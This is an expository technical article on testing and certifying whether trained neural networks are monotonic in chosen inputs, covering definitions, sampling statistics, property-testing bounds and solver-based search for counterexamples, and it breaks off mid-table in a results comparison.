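# Testing and Certifying Monotonicity of Trained Neural Networks

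## What monotonicity requires of a trained network

A predictive model is monotonic in one of its inputs if raising that input, while all the others stay fixed, never lowers the output. Lenders, insurers and safety engineers often want models with this property. A model that scores loan applicants, for example, should not give an applicant a lower score for having a higher income. In a simple scoring formula, where each input has one fixed weight, the signs of the weights show whether the property holds. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of computing units, with thousands or millions of weights that training has adjusted to fit past cases, and nobody can tell whether it is monotonic just by looking at those weights. Testing a network for monotonicity means looking for inputs that break the rule, while certifying it means proving that no such inputs exist.

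A model trained on data that satisfy the rule may still violate it. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five loan applicants, listed here by the duration of their current contract.

| Income (thousands of dollars) | Children | Contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 17.8 | 3 | 5 | no |
| 39.0 | 0 | 11 | medium |
| 25.5 | 2 | 15 | medium |
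| 100.0 | 1 | 20 | high |

In this table, neither a longer contract nor a higher income ever goes with a smaller loan. Sharma and Wehrheim then show a decision tree that reproduces all five decisions. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of threshold questions. This one grants a high loan at incomes of 30 or more if the contract is below 10, but only at incomes of 50 or more if the contract is 10 or longer. An applicant with an income of 30 therefore gets a high loan with a contract of 9 but a medium loan with a contract of 10. No applicant in the table has both a short contract and an income of 30 or more, so the data don't constrain the tree's decisions there.

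Neural networks have the same freedom between their training examples. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks on four public datasets, covering fuel economy, house prices, heart disease and income, and kept the best performer for each. These networks were not monotonic. On the fuel economy data, up to half of the examples had a counterpart that differed only in the features under study and whose output was in the wrong order. The highest share for any dataset was 98%.

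### Definition by pairs of inputs

Let f be the network and let its domain be a box, so that each feature has its own range and every combination of values within those ranges is a possible input. For some features, called monotone features, the output should rise or stay level as the feature increases. The network is partially monotonic if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for any two inputs x and x′ in the domain such that x′ is at least as large as x in every monotone feature and equal to x in all the others. Two inputs that meet this condition but have f(x) > f(x′) form a counterexample pair, and one such pair is enough to show that the network is not partially monotonic.

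The inequality is not strict, so a network whose output does not depend on income is monotonic in income. Some features should lower the output, as a car's weight lowers its fuel economy. Reversing the sign of such a feature turns it into an increasing one. Monotonicity is also defined over a specific domain, so a network can be monotonic for incomes up to 200,000 dollars but not above that.

Sharma and Wehrheim call this property weak monotonicity for a single feature and weak group monotonicity for a set of features. Their strong version drops the condition that the other features stay fixed, so an applicant with a higher income must get at least as large a loan as one with a lower income, whatever else differs between them. The loan tree is weakly monotonic in income because more income never reduces the loan when the contract length is fixed. It is not strongly monotonic, because an income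 of 35 with a contract of 9 gets a high loan, while an income of 40 with a contract of 10 gets a medium one.

Strong monotonicity over a whole domain rules out most useful models, because the output can depend only on the monotonic feature. If a loan model is strongly monotonic in income, two applicants with equal incomes must get equal loans, since each has an income at least as high as the other's and so neither may get the smaller loan. Strong group monotonicity is less restrictive because it compares only inputs that are ordered in every feature of the group, but by the same reasoning the output can depend only on features in the group. Most of the literature means the weak version, as Sharma and Wehrheim note, and "monotonic" has that meaning below.

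*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) also defines individual monotonicity, a property of a network at a single input x. A network has this property if lowering one or more of x's monotone features, while keeping the non-monotone features fixed, never raises the output. A stricter version would also require that raising the monotone features never lowers the output, so that x belongs to no counterexample pair. The two versions can differ at a particular input, but they are equivalent when required at every input in the domain, because every counterexample pair has a larger member, where the original definition fails.

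### Checking one feature at a time

When there are several monotone features, the two inputs in a counterexample may differ in all of them. But it is enough to search for pairs that differ in only one, as Sivaraman and colleagues state for each feature of a jointly monotonic function. The proof moves from one input to the other by changing one coordinate at a time.

Suppose that x′ is at least as large as x in monotone features 1 to k and equal to it elsewhere. Start at x⁰ = x. Replace the first feature by its value in x′ to get x¹, then the second to get x², and continue until xᵏ = x′. Every intermediate point lies in the box, because each of its coordinates comes from x or from x′ and so falls within its range. Each step raises at most one monotone feature and leaves the rest alone. If the network is monotonic in each feature separately, then

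f(x⁰) ≤ f(x¹) ≤ … ≤ f(xᵏ),

and hence f(x) ≤ f(x′). The converse is immediate, since a pair that differs in one feature is a special case of the general pair. The argument also carries some information about size: if the output falls by an amount D between x and x′, at least one of the k steps accounts for a fall of D/k or more.

Checking each feature separately can miss violations of monotonicity if the domain is not a box. Suppose a loan form records both monthly and annual income, and the domain contains only forms where the two figures are consistent. No two forms in the domain then differ in only one income figure, so a separate check of either figure has no pairs to compare. It passes even if the score falls when both figures rise together.

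Checking each feature separately requires checking it across the whole input space, not only along lines through one input. Liu and colleagues found a counterexample in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, using a small network trained with a penalty on falling outputs. The output was meant never to fall as any of four of the 13 features rose. At one person's record, plots of the output against each of the four, with the other features fixed, all looked monotonic. Yet another record with lower or equal values in those four features, and identical values in the rest, had a higher score. Raising the four features one at a time from the second record to the first must therefore lower the output at some step, but that step lies on a line that the four plots do not show.

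### Slopes and ReLU networks

For a differentiable function, monotonicity is equivalent to a condition on single points instead of pairs. As Liu and colleagues state, the function is monotonic exactly when its slope in every monotone feature is at least 0 throughout the domain. The slope in a feature is the partial derivative of the output with respect to it, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone rises. If the slope is negative at some point, a short enough step up in that feature lowers the output. Conversely, if no slope is negative, raising one monotone feature cannot lower the output, because by the mean value theorem the change in output equals the length of the step times the slope at some point between the two inputs. The coordinate-by-coordinate argument extends this to inputs that differ in several monotone features.

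Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, write the condition as a slope greater than 0. This is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, because a monotonic function may have flat stretches.

Many of the networks in this field are ReLU networks, and these are not differentiable everywhere. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is negative the unit is off and outputs 0; when z is positive the unit is on and passes z along unchanged. Once it is clear which units are on, everything that remains is linear. The domain therefore divides into regions with flat faces, and inside each region the slope is constant. For a network with one layer of such units,

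f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

the slope in a feature is the sum of aᵢ times that feature's weight in wᵢ, taken over the units that are on.

On the border between two regions some unit has z = 0. The function usually has a kink there and no derivative. The slope condition survives in a slightly different form: a ReLU network is monotonic exactly when its slopes in the monotone features are at least 0 inside every region. Along a line on which one monotone feature changes, the output then consists of straight segments joined end to end, none of which falls. (If the line happens to run along a border, the result follows by continuity from parallel lines close to it.)

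Assigning a slope at a kink can cause a false alarm. Liu and colleagues' formula counts a unit as on when z is exactly 0. For example, let g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. This function equals 1 throughout the interval, but at x = 0 the formula counts all three units as on and gives a slope of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The convention cannot cause a test to miss a true violation, because a ReLU network that decreases has a negative slope throughout the interior of some region.

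### A small network with a small violation

A network with two inputs is enough to compare the methods:

f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9),

where x and y each run from 0 to 1 and the output should be increasing in x. One may think of x as income and y as the length of a credit history, both rescaled. There is no requirement on y.

On this square the first unit outputs x. The second unit is off where x + y is below 1.9, so the network outputs 2x there and its slope in x is 2. Where x + y is above 1.9, the second unit adds −3 to that slope, making it −1. The region with negative slope in x is a triangle with corners at (0.9, 1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 1). Its area is ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the square.

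The worst violation in the square is on the top edge, y = 1, where the output falls by 0.1, from 1.8 at x = 0.9 to 1.7 at x = 1. For any y up to 0.9, the output rises with x over the whole range.

Some inputs outside the triangle also belong to counterexample pairs. The input (0.87, 1) scores 1.74, and no input with a smaller x and the same y scores higher, so the network is individually monotonic there in Liu and colleagues' sense. But (1, 1) has a larger x and scores only 1.7. Inputs in at least one counterexample pair make up 0.75% of the square.

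### What a check can conclude

A check of a network can end in three ways. It may refute monotonicity by producing a counterexample pair, which anyone can confirm by running the network twice. It may prove monotonicity over the stated domain, in which case confidence in the result depends on the method and its implementation. Or it may be inconclusive.

Tests often end undecided when computing time is short. Liu and colleagues search for the smallest slope in the domain with an optimisation program that can stop early and still return a guaranteed lower bound. If the bound is 0 or more, the network is monotonic, even if the exact minimum is unknown. If the bound is −0.2 and the search has found no violation, the true minimum might be 0.1 or −0.1, so the network may or may not be monotonic.

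A certifier is sound if it never declares a non-monotonic network monotonic. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound. A certifier is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every monotonic network and refutes every non-monotonic one. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete because they leave some cases undecided in order to run faster.

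Any result also has a coverage, which is the part of the domain it applies to. A proof that the small network above is increasing in x for all y up to 0.9 would be correct and cover 90% of the square, but the network would still not be monotonic on the whole square. A test on individual pairs covers only those pairs, and a certificate of individual monotonicity covers only comparisons with one particular input.

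### Who requires monotonicity

For lending, Polo-Molina and colleagues cite Article 179(1)(a) of the EU Capital Requirements Regulation. This article concerns internal ratings-based (IRB) models, which banks use to estimate credit risk when calculating how much capital they must hold. According to the European Banking Authority's report *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), the article requires that estimates "shall be plausible and intuitive" and rest on the material drivers of risk. The article does not mention monotonicity.

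The authority itself comes closer to requiring monotonicity, but does not name it as a requirement. The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) warns that machine learning can produce non-intuitive estimates, and uses the word "monotonic" only to describe linear regression. Both documents recommend that banks analyse how each risk driver relates to the output, *ceteris paribus*, and assess whether that relationship makes economic sense. Earlier guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017), ask banks to check that risk drivers contribute "in line with their economic meaning". Similarly, the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects them to support plausibility with explainability tools that show, among other things, how the output relates to each driver. This expectation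 appears in its current guide to internal models (ECB, 2026), whose section on machine learning does not name monotonicity either.

Polo-Molina and colleagues infer that the regulation in effect enforces monotonicity for features such as a credit history score. That is reasonable for credit history, because it is hard to call an estimate intuitive if a better history makes a borrower look riskier. But whether "plausible" implies "monotonic" depends on the feature, and the bank has to justify that inference. For example, risk might plausibly be higher for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers. The rules also mainly concern capital calculations. They affect loan decisions indirectly, by requiring that a bank's internal ratings play an essential role in its credit approval.

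These documents also don't require proof. They refer to statistical analysis and explanation, and the usual tools for that can miss a violation. The EBA lists one such tool, the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. For the small network above, averaging evenly over y gives a curve in x whose slope never drops below 1.7, because the output falls at only a few values of y and the rises at other values outweigh those falls. Another is the individual conditional expectation plot, which varies one feature for one applicant. In Liu and colleagues' COMPAS case, a set of these plots showed no violation even though one existed.

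Sharma and Wehrheim point out that monotonicity helps a bank justify its decisions, since it can say that one customer got a larger loan than another because of a higher income. Without monotonicity, customers may also benefit from understating their position, which Liu and colleagues treat as a form of attack on the model. In the small network, an applicant at (1, 1) who reports x = 0.9 raises their score from 1.7 to 1.8.

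In engineering, monotonicity can be required for physical safety. Sivaraman and colleagues give the example of a drone that should slow down as it gets closer to the ground.

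## Random testing and what a clean sample proves

Running the network on some inputs and comparing the outputs is the least compute-intensive way to look for violations. The three common forms of this check are plots of the output against one feature, slopes at sampled points, and comparisons of outputs on sampled pairs.

A one-feature plot takes one record, varies a monotone feature over its range and draws the output. In the small network f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + y − 1.9), the output falls somewhere along x only if the applicant's y is above 0.9. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, this happens for one applicant in ten. The plot can still miss the fall if its points are too far apart. For an applicant with y = 0.95, the output rises to 1.9 at x = 0.95 and then drops to 1.85 at x = 1. A plot with points only at steps of 0.1 shows 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 1.85 at x = 1, so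 it looks monotonic. At this spacing, the fall is visible only for y above about 0.967, or one applicant in thirty.

Finer spacing does not help if the output falls along a different line. In the COMPAS case, all four plots through one person's record looked monotonic, but changing the four features together exposed a violation. Liu and colleagues also plotted the output along the straight line between the two records in the counterexample, which clearly shows the violation, but drawing that line requires finding the second record first.

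The second check computes slopes at sampled points. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, also gives the slopes in all input features at once, using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. A point fails if the slope in any monotone feature is negative.

The third check draws an input, raises one or more of its monotone features and compares the two outputs. The violation rate can depend heavily on how many features rise together. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) tested networks that score risk from a sequence of 24 exposures, such as a borrower's use of a credit limit over time. Raising an exposure should never lower the score. On one synthetic task, ordinary recurrent networks broke this rule on 9.5% of random pairs, but on 39.3% of pairs in which only one exposure rose. On another task the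 two rates were close, at 40.5% and 42.7%. A likely reason for the gap on the first task is that when several features rise together, the increases in output from some hide the decreases from others. If raising several features together lowers the output, raising them one at a time must lower it at some step, but a drop at one step does not always lower the output overall.

Rounding errors can also make an output appear to fall. Tan therefore counts a violation only when the output falls by more than a small tolerance. Smaller falls pass the test, so a test report should give the tolerance along with the number of violations.

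### The statistics of a clean sample

Let p be the probability that one random sample shows a violation. A single sample misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After n clean samples, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate p is about 3/n. The exact bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Both approximations make the bound slightly too high, which is the safe direction. For 1,000 clean samples, the exact bound is 0.2991% and 3/n gives 0.3%.

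The 95% confidence level means that if the true violation rate were above the bound, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the network has a 95% probability of being monotonic, and no finite number of samples brings the bound down to 0.

If the sample does contain a violation, the network is not monotonic, and the only open question is how common violations are. For k violations in n samples, the exact binomial interval (also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval) answers this with at least 95% confidence. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would:

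Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i)·p_Lⁱ·(1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025,

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(n, i)·p_Uⁱ·(1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. Five violations in 1,000 samples give an interval from 0.16% to 1.16%. With no violations, the lower limit is 0 and the second equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate.

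These formulas assume independent samples, but pair tests often break that assumption. In one of Tan's checks, each set of 1,000 pairs came from 20 base sequences, with 50 increases applied to each. Suppose someone tested the small network the same way, with 20 random applicants and 50 increases in x for each. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 applicants would have a y of 0.9 or less, and then no pair could violate the rule, however many increases the tester tried. Only the applicants are independent samples, so the relevant bound is about 3/20, or 15%, rather than 3/1,000. The dependence between pairs didn't matter in Tan's check because those networks were monotonic by construction.

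The formulas also assume that the samples were not used to choose the network. If a developer retrains until a fixed set of test points shows no violations, the developer has used those points to select the network, and the bound no longer holds. The final network then has to be tested on fresh points.

### Points and pairs in the small network

In the small network, the region with a negative slope in x covers 0.5% of the square, so a uniformly random point lands in it with probability 0.005. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the number of points n must satisfy 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6, or 598 points.

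For random pairs, draw y uniformly, draw two values of x uniformly, and compare the outputs at the smaller and the larger x. A violation requires y above 0.9. Write t = y − 0.9. The output then peaks at x = c, where c = 1 − t, and falls from there to x = 1. If the larger x is c + u, with u between 0 and t, the output there is 2c − u. The smaller x has a higher output if it lies between c − u/2 and c + u, a stretch of length 3u/2. Either of the two draws may be the larger one, so the probability of a violation is

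∫₀^0.1 ∫₀^t 2·(3u/2) du dt = ∫₀^0.1 (3/2)·t² dt = ½·0.1³ = 0.0005.

This is a tenth of the rate for slopes, and a 95% chance of detection now takes about 5,990 pairs.

The rates differ because a pair test needs two draws to land in the right place, while a slope test needs only one. In a pair test, the larger x must land in the triangle and the smaller x in a short stretch next to or inside the triangle. Each draw has a 0.005 chance of landing in the triangle, and the other draw then has a 5% chance, on average, of landing in the right stretch, so a pair meets both conditions with probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

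Pairs that are close together avoid most of this loss. If the two values of x are always 0.01 apart, the violation rate is about 0.0044, nearly the rate for slopes. However, each fall is then at most 0.01, so the numerical tolerance must be smaller than that.

| What one sample consists of | Chance of showing a violation | Samples for 95% detection | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at one point | 0.005 | 598 | 598, plus slope computations |
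| Outputs at two random values of x | 0.0005 | 5,990 | 11,980 |
| Outputs at two values of x, 0.01 apart | 0.0044 | 680 | 1,360 |
| One-feature plot with 11 values of x | 0.033 | 89 | 979 |

The number of samples needed rises quickly as violations get smaller. If the triangle had sides of length δ instead of 0.1, the slope rate would be δ²/2 and the rate for random pairs would be δ³/2. With δ = 0.01, detecting the violation with 95% probability would take about 60,000 points or 6 million random pairs.

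Slopes are not always the better choice. Consider the one-input network

h(x) = 1 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.501)

on the interval from 0 to 1. Its output is 1 up to x = 0.5, drops to 0 by x = 0.501 and stays there. Only 0.1% of points have a negative slope, but about half of all random pairs violate the rule, because the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the drop. Slope tests do well on falls that are gentle and wide, and pairs with a large gap do well on falls that are steep and narrow. Since a tester seldom knows in advance which kind a network has, it makes sense to run both.

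### Where the samples come from

A violation rate depends on the distribution of inputs. The small network's rate is 0.5% for points drawn uniformly from the square. It is 0 for a lender whose applicants all have a y of 0.9 or less, and 12.5% for a lender whose applicants are spread evenly over the corner where x and y are both above 0.8. A clean sample of the first lender's applicants therefore gives no information about the second lender's rate.

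Uniform points and real records can also give different rates for the same model, because a uniform point combines feature values at random. Liu and colleagues used the Blog Feedback dataset to predict how many comments a blog post will attract. The dataset has 276 features, and hardly any real post looks like a random combination of their values.

Training can widen the difference. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) found that the choice of penalty on falling outputs determines where in the input space the network becomes monotonic. Liu and colleagues, for example, apply their penalty at 1,024 uniformly drawn points in each training step. Testing such a network on uniform points draws from the same distribution as the penalty, so the network may look much more monotonic in the test than it is on real records.

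Sampling from the data estimates how often the network violates monotonicity on inputs like those seen so far, which is what matters for most customers. It provides little information about unusual inputs, including those someone has altered to get a better score. Sampling from the box includes unusual inputs, but the resulting rate is a share of the box's volume and doesn't translate directly into a number of people.

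A tester can also draw half of the samples from the data and half from the box. The overall violation rate is then the average of the two rates, so a clean sample of n bounds that average by 3/n and each separate rate by 6/n. Reporting the two halves separately is more informative because it shows where violations occur. Neither half covers the space between ordinary records and random points, but a tester can sample it by taking points partway along the line from a record to a random point. *Monotonicity Regularization* likewise uses mixtures of training records and random points in its training penalty, and reports that earlier penalties gave models that were monotonic in only a small volume of the input space.

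None of these schemes uses earlier results to decide where to look next, as a directed search does.

### Distance to the nearest monotonic function

A violation rate measures how often a certain kind of sample fails, not how much of the function would have to change to make it monotonic. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, uses this second quantity to define how far a function is from monotonic. It is the study of how few queries are needed to distinguish a monotonic function from one that is far from monotonic.

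The best-understood case is a Boolean function, which takes d yes-or-no inputs and returns 0 or 1. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) defines such a function's distance from monotonicity as the smallest fraction of its 2^d outputs that must be changed to make it monotonic. The function is ε-far from monotonic if this distance is at least ε. A tester must accept any monotonic function and reject any ε-far function, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for a function that is neither. A one-sided tester always accepts monotonic functions, so it rejects only when it has found a violation.

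A function can have many violating pairs and still have a small distance to monotonicity. For example, a function of two binary inputs that is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other three points has three violating pairs, all containing (0, 0). Changing the output at (0, 0) to 0 repairs all three, so the distance is 1/4. In general, as Minzer recalls, the number of outputs that must change equals the largest number of violating pairs that share no points.

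The same rule applies to a fixed table of records with yes-or-no decisions. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and colleagues (2026) use it in *Streaming Algorithms for Monotonicity Testing* to estimate how many decisions must change when the list of ordered pairs is too long to store. Their algorithm comes within any chosen percentage of the true number and reads through the list roughly √N times for N records. Such a result covers only the records in the table.

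### How many queries a tester needs

The simplest tester is the edge tester, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. It picks a random input, switches one random variable from 0 to 1 or back, and rejects if the output is lower where the variable is 1. Its analysis relies on a theorem that if a function is ε-far from monotonic, at least a constant times ε/d of all such comparisons are violations. On the order of d/ε random comparisons are therefore enough to find a violation with good probability.

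The factor d is unavoidable for this tester. Suppose a Boolean function returns the opposite of its first input and ignores the others. Half of its outputs must change to make it monotonic, the most any Boolean function can require. But only the 1 in d comparisons that switch the first input reveal the violation.

Raising many variables together makes it more likely that they include one that lowers the output, but in some functions it also makes it more likely that the other variables hide the fall. Testers that compare more distant pairs have to balance these two effects. The best of them draws the number of variables to raise at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Khot, Minzer and Safra (2018) proved that √d/ε² queries are enough for this tester, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses of pair testers gave bounds of about d^(7/8) and then d^(5/6) queries for a fixed ε, according to *Boolean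 function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Chen and colleagues then showed that no tester can do much better. For every constant c > 0, there is a distance at which any tester needs at least on the order of d^(1/2 − c) queries, even if it can choose each query based on earlier answers and may sometimes reject a monotonic function. The best previous lower bound for such testers was about d^(1/3).

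For their proof, Chen and colleagues construct functions whose violations are hard to find. Each function divides most of the middle of the input space, where about half the variables are 1, into a huge number of regions. In the monotonic version, the output is constant within each region. In the other version, it follows one secret variable in some regions and reverses it in the rest. To tell the two versions apart, a tester must query two points in the same region that differ in the secret variable. A query that changes many more than √d variables will usually leave the region, so each query can test only about √d variables, and testing all d takes roughly √d queries. Simpler constructions of this kind allow shortcuts, which they block by subdividing the regions over several levels.

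The distance in this result shrinks as c approaches 0, so the result did not rule out a tester with d^0.49 queries for, say, ε = 0.001. Minzer proved a lower bound of d^(1/2 − o(1)) queries for some fixed distance, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as d grows. He did this by feeding many copies of a function into a carefully chosen monotonic function. The combination is monotonic if the original is, and a constant distance from monotonic if the original is even slightly non-monotonic.

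These results describe how the number of queries grows but leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so a practitioner cannot use them to compute a sample size as they can with 3/n.

### Real-valued functions

Most networks take numbers as inputs and return a number. If each input has k possible levels, *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a tester that makes on the order of d·log k/ε queries. The distance is again the fraction of input points whose output must change to make the function monotone. The bound grows without limit as the grid gets finer, which suggests a problem for continuous inputs.

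Ferreira Pinto (2023), in *Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L¹ Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions*, explains that no tester can work there with a distance that counts changed outputs, because perturbations too small to detect can make a monotonic function far from monotonic. The function 1 − 10⁻⁹·x illustrates why this distance is a poor measure. It falls everywhere, so making it monotonic requires changing practically every output, but none by more than a billionth.

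The alternative is to measure how much the outputs must change on average, which is the L¹ distance. Without a further assumption, a tiny region with enormous values could account for the whole distance, and any sample could miss it. Ferreira Pinto therefore assumes that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that no slope in any feature is steeper than a known number L. The tester repeatedly picks a random point and a random feature, and rejects if the slope there is negative. It needs on the order of dL/ε slope queries.

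The L¹ distance is at most a constant times the average, over all points, of the total steepness of the negative slopes, so if the function is ε-far, this average is at least a constant times ε. Since no single slope contributes more than L, a random feature at a random point must then have a negative slope with probability at least a constant times ε/(dL). The Lipschitz assumption makes the bound account for the network h above, whose steep drop slope tests rarely hit, because h has an L of 1,000 and the required number of queries is correspondingly large. Ferreira Pinto also proved that no tester restricted to slopes in single features can improve on dL/ε by more than a constant factor.

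*Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, 2024) reduced the dependence on d to about √d by raising several features together. The tester picks a probability at random from 1, ½, ¼ and so on, includes each feature with that probability, and checks the slope in the combined direction. For functions whose output changes by at most M times the straight-line distance between inputs, √d·M²/ε² queries suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε now refers to the root-mean-square change in the output. The √d is optimal among testers that fix their queries in advance and check only ordered pairs or slopes in upward directions.

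Testing a neural network takes less work than this count suggests, because backpropagation gives all the slopes at a point together. The inequality behind the 2024 result implies that in an ε-far function the squares of the negative slopes, summed over the features, average at least a constant times ε² over all points. The sum at any one point is at most M². The fraction of points with a negative slope in some feature is therefore at least a constant times ε²/M², and on the order of M²/ε² random points are enough to find one, whatever the number of features. However, the tester needs a valid value of M, and a bound that is ten times too high multiplies the number of points by 100.

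All of these bounds concern uniformly distributed inputs. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) extends testing to inputs whose features are independent but not uniform. For the case where the distribution can be arbitrary and the tester sees only samples from it, the same paper cites a lower bound by Halevy and Kushilevitz on the order of 2^d queries. Loan applicants' features are correlated, so this harder case applies to customer data. A simple violation rate on the same data needs only 3/n reasoning, with no dependence on d, but it measures a different quantity from the distance to monotonicity. A network can rise around every record and still give a lower score to a record that is larger in the monotone features, as long as the score falls somewhere between the records. Slopes at the records then show no violations, while the distance measured on the records may be large.

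### What it means to pass

Even an ideal tester would be allowed to accept the small network. The smallest change that would make it monotonic is to flatten the output around and beyond its peak for each y above 0.9. Averaged over the whole square, this changes the output by 0.0001, on a score that runs from 0 to 2. With ε = 0.001, the network is neither monotonic nor ε-far from monotonic, so the tester's guarantee does not cover it. Yet an applicant at (1, 1) can gain 0.1 by reporting a lower x.

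Passing a one-sided tester therefore supports the claim that the network is within ε of a monotonic function. If the network is ε-far from monotonic, a single run accepts it with probability at most 1/3, and three independent runs all accept it with probability at most 1/27, or about 3.7%. More runs reduce the chance of error further, but they can't establish that the network is exactly monotonic.

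Making ε smaller does not turn the tester into a practical proof. A Boolean function with a single wrong output is at distance 1/2^d from monotonicity. With ε that small, the edge tester needs on the order of d·2^d random comparisons, but only d·2^(d−1) distinct comparisons exist. Checking them all would be simpler and would prove monotonicity. That takes about 10 million comparisons for 20 yes-or-no features, which is easy for a computer, but about 28 quadrillion for 50 features.

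## Directed search for violations

A directed search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, so it can find rarer violations than random testing with the same number of tests. It can refute monotonicity but never prove it. Most of the methods below treat the model as a black box, so the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights.

### Spreading the tests out

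Adaptive random testing uses the positions of earlier tests but not their results. At each step it draws a batch of random candidates and keeps the one furthest from all the tests chosen so far. In monotonicity testing each test is a pair of inputs, so Sharma and Wehrheim had to define a distance between pairs. For the pairs (x, x′) and (z, z′), with midpoints m and n, it is

½·| ‖x − x′‖ − ‖z − z′‖ | + ½·‖m − n‖,

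where ‖·‖ is straight-line length. Two pairs are far apart if one spans a much longer step than the other, or if they lie in different parts of the domain.

Suppose the only test so far on the unit square raises x from 0.2 to 0.4 at y = 0.5. A candidate that raises x from 0.3 to 0.5 at the same y has the same length and a midpoint 0.1 away, so its distance is 0.05. A second candidate, which raises x from 0.2 to 1 at y = 0.9, is longer by 0.6 and has a midpoint 0.5 away. Its distance is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the method keeps the second candidate.

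Sharma and Wehrheim start with 100 random pairs and add one pair at a time, each chosen from a batch of 50, until they have 1,000. Choosing the pairs takes about 25 million distance calculations and most of the running time. The distance also ignores direction. A rise in income and an equally large rise in credit history around the same midpoint have distance 0 between them, even though a model may be monotonic in one feature and not in the other.

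### Searching a stand-in model

Sharma and Wehrheim propose verification-based testing as an improvement. This method also uses the black-box model's outputs. The tester fits a simple model to the black box, uses logic to find counterexamples in the simple model, and then tries them on the black box.

The tester begins by running the black box on a set of inputs, about 90% of them random and the rest from the training data. A standard learning algorithm fits a decision tree to the results. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, so a program can easily translate the whole tree into a logical formula. Suppose that the fitted tree is the loan tree from the opening example. With no loan coded as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, its rules are:

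| Contract | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | below 30 | 0 |
| below 10 | 30 or more | 2 |
| 10 or more | below 50 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | 2 |

To check whether the loan is monotonic in contract length, the formula includes these rules twice, once for each of two applicants, and adds the conditions

contract₁ ≤ contract₂, income₁ = income₂, loan₁ > loan₂.

The tester passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula over arithmetic has a solution and returns one if it does. Here Z3 returns contract lengths of 9 and 10 at an income of 30. The solutions are all pairs with an income of at least 30 but less than 50 and contract lengths on either side of the threshold at 10. If the formula instead compares two incomes at the same contract length, it has no solution, because the tree is monotonic in income.

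The pair that Z3 finds is a counterexample for the tree but only a candidate for the black box. Fitting a new tree after every failed candidate would be slow, so the method first generates variations of the pair. It can exclude a value that Z3 has already returned. With contract₁ = 9 excluded, Z3 returns a contract of 8. It can also reverse one condition on the path that either applicant takes through the tree, which forces Z3 into other branches. Reversing a condition produces nothing new in the loan tree, because only one pair of leaves breaks the rule. In Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments, excluding values generally gave a higher share of real violations for ordinary (weak) monotonicity, while reversing conditions did better for strong monotonicity.

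The tester then runs the black box on all the candidates. If the outputs for any pair are in the wrong order, the tester reports the pair and stops. Otherwise, it adds the inputs on which the tree and the black box disagree to the training records, fits a new tree, and searches again. The search ends after about 1,000 tests, or earlier if Z3 finds no new candidates.

### Results on 90 models

Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models by running nine learning algorithms on ten public datasets, then searched the models for violations. Eight of the algorithms were standard, and the ninth was LightGBM, a library that builds ensembles of decision trees, in a mode that should guarantee monotonicity. They compared their method with adaptive random testing and with property-based testing, in which a library (here Hypothesis, for Python) generates inputs to look for violations of a stated property. Each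 method could test about 1,000 pairs per model, and they ran every experiment ten times.

| Learning algorithm (10 models each) | Property-based | Adaptive random | Verification-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
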